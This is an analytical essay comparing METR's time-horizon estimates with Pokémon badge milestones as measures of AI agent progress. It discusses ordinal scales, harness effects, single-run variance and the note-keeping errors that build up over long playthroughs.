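METR's estimates can also depend on a small share of its tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 samples. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours but none that take two to four. The fitted curve had to accommodate both results and gave a horizon of 59 minutes, which a few more three-hour tasks could have changed considerably. But even 14 separate tasks are better than one game, where mistaking a single switch for decoration can delay every later milestone.

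A milestone chart looks more precise than METR's graph only because it has no error bars. METR estimates Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A main author on METR's method writes that METR means this interval seriously. The author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes such wide intervals for failing to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly better model released 15 months later. That criticism is fair when comparing two models, and it applies more strongly to Pokémon, where a single run has no interval at all.

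METR picks a harness for each model, so its conditions aren't perfectly constant, but it makes that choice on a small set of practice tasks before it sees the results that count. On the Pokémon streams, developers changed the harness after watching a model get stuck at the same points the public was using to measure its progress. Karten and colleagues discuss the early Claude and Gemini runs alongside one in which GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps, and conclude that differences in games, harnesses and criteria made meaningful comparison impossible.

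Keeping tasks private stops models from memorising METR's answers, but it doesn't stop companies from training on similar work. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, so a test made of such tasks tends to overestimate real-world performance unless they are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. Pokémon may have a small advantage because companies have less commercial reason to train a model on a children's game than on software, but the walkthroughs in the training text probably cancel out that advantage.

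Models reached the end of the game in 2025 and METR's 16-hour limit in 2026. METR can raise that limit by adding longer tasks to the same scale. But once a model has finished Pokémon, testers have to either switch to another game, whose milestones have no fixed relation to the old ones, or start measuring speed. *SpeedrunBench* measures speed, and the three models that tied at one badge differed threefold in the number of frames they needed.

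METR also had to build tasks and time people on them before it could test any model. The same METR author calls this "super expensive" and says the team did the least work that would give a robust result. Pokémon already exists, so anyone with a harness and a few hundred dollars can start a run.

### A ranking without distances

Milestones form an ordinal scale, which ranks results but doesn't measure the distances between them. An agent with eight badges has got further than one with four, but not necessarily twice as far.

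The apparent size of an improvement depends on which events count as milestones. The PokéAgent Challenge has 15 milestones, and the last is victory over the first Gym Leader. An agent that improves from seven milestones to 14 doubles its score on that list, but its badge count stays at zero.

The order of milestones isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. If three models, released a year apart, win two, four and eight badges, the count doubles every year. But if the second, fourth and eighth badges are the 12th, 18th and 30th entries on a longer list of events, the same models improve by 50% in the first year and 67% in the next. Nothing in the game makes either list the correct one, so the annual doubling reflects the choice of list and can't support a forecast.

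METR measures time horizons in units of fixed size, so two hours of skilled work is twice as much as one. This lets METR fit a trend to the horizons and calculate a doubling time. It also helps that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. METR argues that the long-run slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

METR warns that doubling an AI's time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs half as many human interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more labour to fix.

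Testers could give the milestone axis a unit by timing human players. Karten and colleagues did this for one stretch of Emerald, which average players completed in 1 hour 22 minutes. If testers timed players to every badge, a chart could show human hours instead of badges, and equal distances on it would represent equal amounts of playing time. The chart would still describe only one game, and its hours would not be interchangeable with METR's.

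### Claude's horizons and badges side by side

METR has measured time horizons for most of the Claude versions that played Pokémon Red on the public stream. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons, calculated before the March 2026 correction, on its original and enlarged task suites. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

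| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, enlarged suite | Furthest point in Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | Three badges |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 minutes | Not given | No fourth badge |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | Three badges, Celadon City |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 minutes | Not given | No fourth badge |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | Not given | No fourth badge |
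| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | Eight badges, Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | 719 minutes | Eight badges, Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not given | Not given | Finished the game |

Badge counts and time horizons rank the models in broadly the same order, since the two models with the longest horizons are also the two that won eight badges. But the horizon grew by a similar factor at each step, while the badge count rose only once. The horizon grew 2.2-fold from 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 with no additional badges, 2.4-fold from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 with five more, and about 2.2-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with none. The last increase in horizon is the least certain, because Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks alone.

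Between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, the time horizon rose from 60 to 101 minutes while the badge count stayed at three. The confidence intervals overlap too much for the horizon estimates alone to establish an improvement. The stream provides further evidence of one, because Opus 4 reached its third badge sooner and then went on to two more towns. In this case, the horizon reflected the change better than the badge count did.

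Agreement on the order is weak evidence that the two measures capture the same ability. The badge count splits the seven models with a time horizon into only two groups, five with fewer than four badges and two with eight. If horizons were unrelated to badges, the two eight-badge models would still have the longest horizons one time in 21. But those two models are also the newest, so release date predicts the groups just as well, and so would any other ability that improved with each generation, such as solving mathematics problems.

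Comparing models that different companies released at about the same time is more informative, and here milestones and time horizons rank the models differently. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) lists both Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4 among the models METR had evaluated. According to tdko, in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, METR found a horizon of only 39 minutes for Gemini's June version, compared with about 80 for Opus 4. Yet Gemini finished Blue that spring, while Opus 4 won three badges in Red. Gemini's stronger harness may explain most of the reversal, in which case the harness affected the milestone more than a twofold difference in horizon did.

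### Does a finished game mean a 25-hour horizon?

If a horizon is the length of task a model can complete, a finished game might seem to give one. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* assumes that a person needs about 25 hours to finish the game. This is reasonable, since Game Rant gives a HowLongToBeat figure of 26 hours for the main story of Red and Blue. By this reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a horizon of at least 25 hours when it finished Blue on 2 May 2025.

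METR's estimates for that spring are much shorter. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, a frontier model at the time, at around 110 minutes, and METR's enlarged suite later gave an estimate of 121. A 25-hour game is about twelve times the later estimate. o3 also finished Red by June, so the gap doesn't come only from comparing two companies' models. The game is nearly forty times as long as the 39-minute estimate for Gemini's June version, though that is a later version than the one that finished in May.

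Much of the gap comes from what counts as success. METR limits the tokens and time for each attempt and scores it as a pass or a fail. A Pokémon run can continue for as long as someone is willing to pay for it, and people count only the eventual result. In a simple model, a 26-hour game has 13 two-hour stages, and an agent has a 50% chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing all 13 on the first attempt is 1 in 8,192. If it can repeat each stage until it passes, it will eventually finish, after an average of only 26 stage attempts in total.

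Pokémon comes close to allowing unlimited retries, because few mistakes end a run. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. This delayed the run but didn't end it. On a software task with one final submission, a similar oversight could make the model fail.

Retries help only if the agent has some chance of passing each stage. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If each of the 13 stages had a one-in-three chance of being impossible for the agent, more than 99% of games would contain at least one impossible stage. A harness can remove such obstacles, as Zhang's pathfinder did for Gemini in the Team Rocket Hideout.

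The 26-hour figure also overstates the game's length in METR's sense. METR reserves long task lengths for work that people can't easily split up, and Pokémon only partly fits. The player's team and items carry over from one town to the next, but a person who took over a game at four badges could continue without knowing how the earlier battles went. Much of the play is walking, reading dialogue and winning easy battles.

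The size of the gap also depends on which people are the baseline. HowLongToBeat's figure describes ordinary players, while METR asks skilled professionals to work as fast as they can. A commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* mentions a program that finished Red without glitches in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017, a time that a human beat the following year. The fastest people are therefore about 14 times as fast as ordinary players, and o3's gap would disappear if they were the baseline.

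Speedrunners have memorized the game, so they are not very comparable to METR's contractors, who are new to each task. Speedrunners may be more comparable to a model that has read the walkthroughs. METR's human times are noisy too, but much less so. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

Poor vision should have made the gap larger. METR reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive the screen badly. At that ratio, o3's horizon would be one to three minutes, and the game would be roughly 500 to 1,200 times as long as its horizon. The streams' heavy harnesses helped avoid this problem by supplying much of the information as text.

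The PokéAgent Challenge allows a more direct check because its route takes an average player 82 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on METR's original suite, so METR's curve would give it slightly better than even odds on an 82-minute software task. It completed the whole route in the organisers' harness, but no frontier model made more than trivial progress without a sophisticated harness. Depending on the harness, the same route can therefore look much easier or much harder than METR's curve would predict.

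The later Claude runs show that no fixed factor converts game milestones into time horizons. Opus 4.6 never finished Pokémon Red, although its horizon was more than ten times as long as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had finished a nearly identical game. Estimating a model's horizon from a finished game requires knowing how much help the model had and how long it could keep trying.

### What a single run can show

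Even with identical harnesses, the worse model can come out ahead if each model is run only once. Suppose, as a simplification, that two agents spend nearly all their time at choke points, and that the time each spends there follows an exponential distribution. An agent's chance of getting out in the next hour is then the same however long it has been stuck, which is roughly true of blind searching. Suppose also that the slower agent takes twice as long on average.

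While both agents are stuck, the faster one is twice as likely to get out first, so the slower one gets out first one time in three.

Now let each agent pass through four such places in a row. The slower one wins if it makes its fourth exit before the faster one does. The faster one may have made k = 0, 1, 2 or 3 exits by then, and each case has this probability:

C(3 + k, k) × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3)ᵏ

C(3 + k, k) is the number of possible orders in which the earlier exits can occur. Adding the four cases gives:

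(1/81) × (1 + 8/3 + 40/9 + 160/27) ≈ 0.17

The agent that is half as fast still finishes first about 17% of the time.

The same model gives a rough estimate of the error bars that milestone charts lack. If two agents were equally good, one would still appear at least 4.4 times as fast as the other in about one pair of runs in 20, and a twofold difference between single runs would not be unusual. Opus 4.6 needed less than a sixth of Opus 4.5's steps to reach Victory Road, so luck alone probably doesn't explain that difference.

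Real runs could vary less or more than this. An agent that keeps good notes doesn't search blindly, which should make its times more consistent. But one building can take up half a run, as Cinnabar Mansion did for Opus 4.5. The total time then depends mainly on that building, and the other choke points do less to average out luck.

Bradshaw's estimate that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs is therefore sensible. He had seen Claude take very different amounts of time to leave Mt. Moon, depending on how it happened to wander. In the simple model, comparing each agent's total time over ten playthroughs cuts the chance of picking the wrong winner from 17% to about 0.1%.

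Ten playthroughs by each agent would still not settle small differences. An agent that took 25% longer on average would have the lower total about one time in six. Viewers judged the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 modest, and confirming a difference of that size could take many more than ten runs of each.

Testers could cut costs by saving the game just before each choke point and running every model from there many times. They would also get success rates and error bars much sooner. But each run would begin with a fresh history, so the test would not capture the mistakes that build up over a long run.

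### Errors that accumulate

Full playthroughs test very long continuous work, which METR's suite does not. None of the suite's 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. Claude and Gemini played for weeks or months. According to Karten and colleagues, even reaching the first badge in Emerald requires thousands of steps and millions of reasoning tokens, and the harness has to condense the history along the way.

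Some faults are so rare that they show up only in runs this long. Gemini's second run of Blue involved about 370 summaries. Suppose, for illustration, that each summary has a 1% chance of introducing a false belief. An agent would get through a task with five summaries without picking up a false belief about 95% of the time. Over 370 summaries, that chance falls to about 2%, and the agent would pick up three or four false beliefs on average. Its success would then depend on noticing and correcting them.

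The Claude stream had several failures of this kind. For example, 3.7 Sonnet deleted its notes on Mt. Moon too early, and Opus 4.5 kept false notes about Cinnabar Mansion. A company that wants an agent to manage a project for a month would want to know about such failures but couldn't infer them from a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks.

Pokémon is still an easy setting for long work in some respects. The final goal never changes, and earning a badge clearly confirms success. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically rather than algorithmically. An agent on a real project may have to work for days without such a clear sign of progress.

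Testers could measure the damage from bad notes without repeating whole playthroughs. They could have the same model continue many times from one save late in a run, sometimes with its own notes and sometimes with notes a person had corrected. If the model progressed much faster with the corrected notes, memory errors would account for much of its earlier slow progress.
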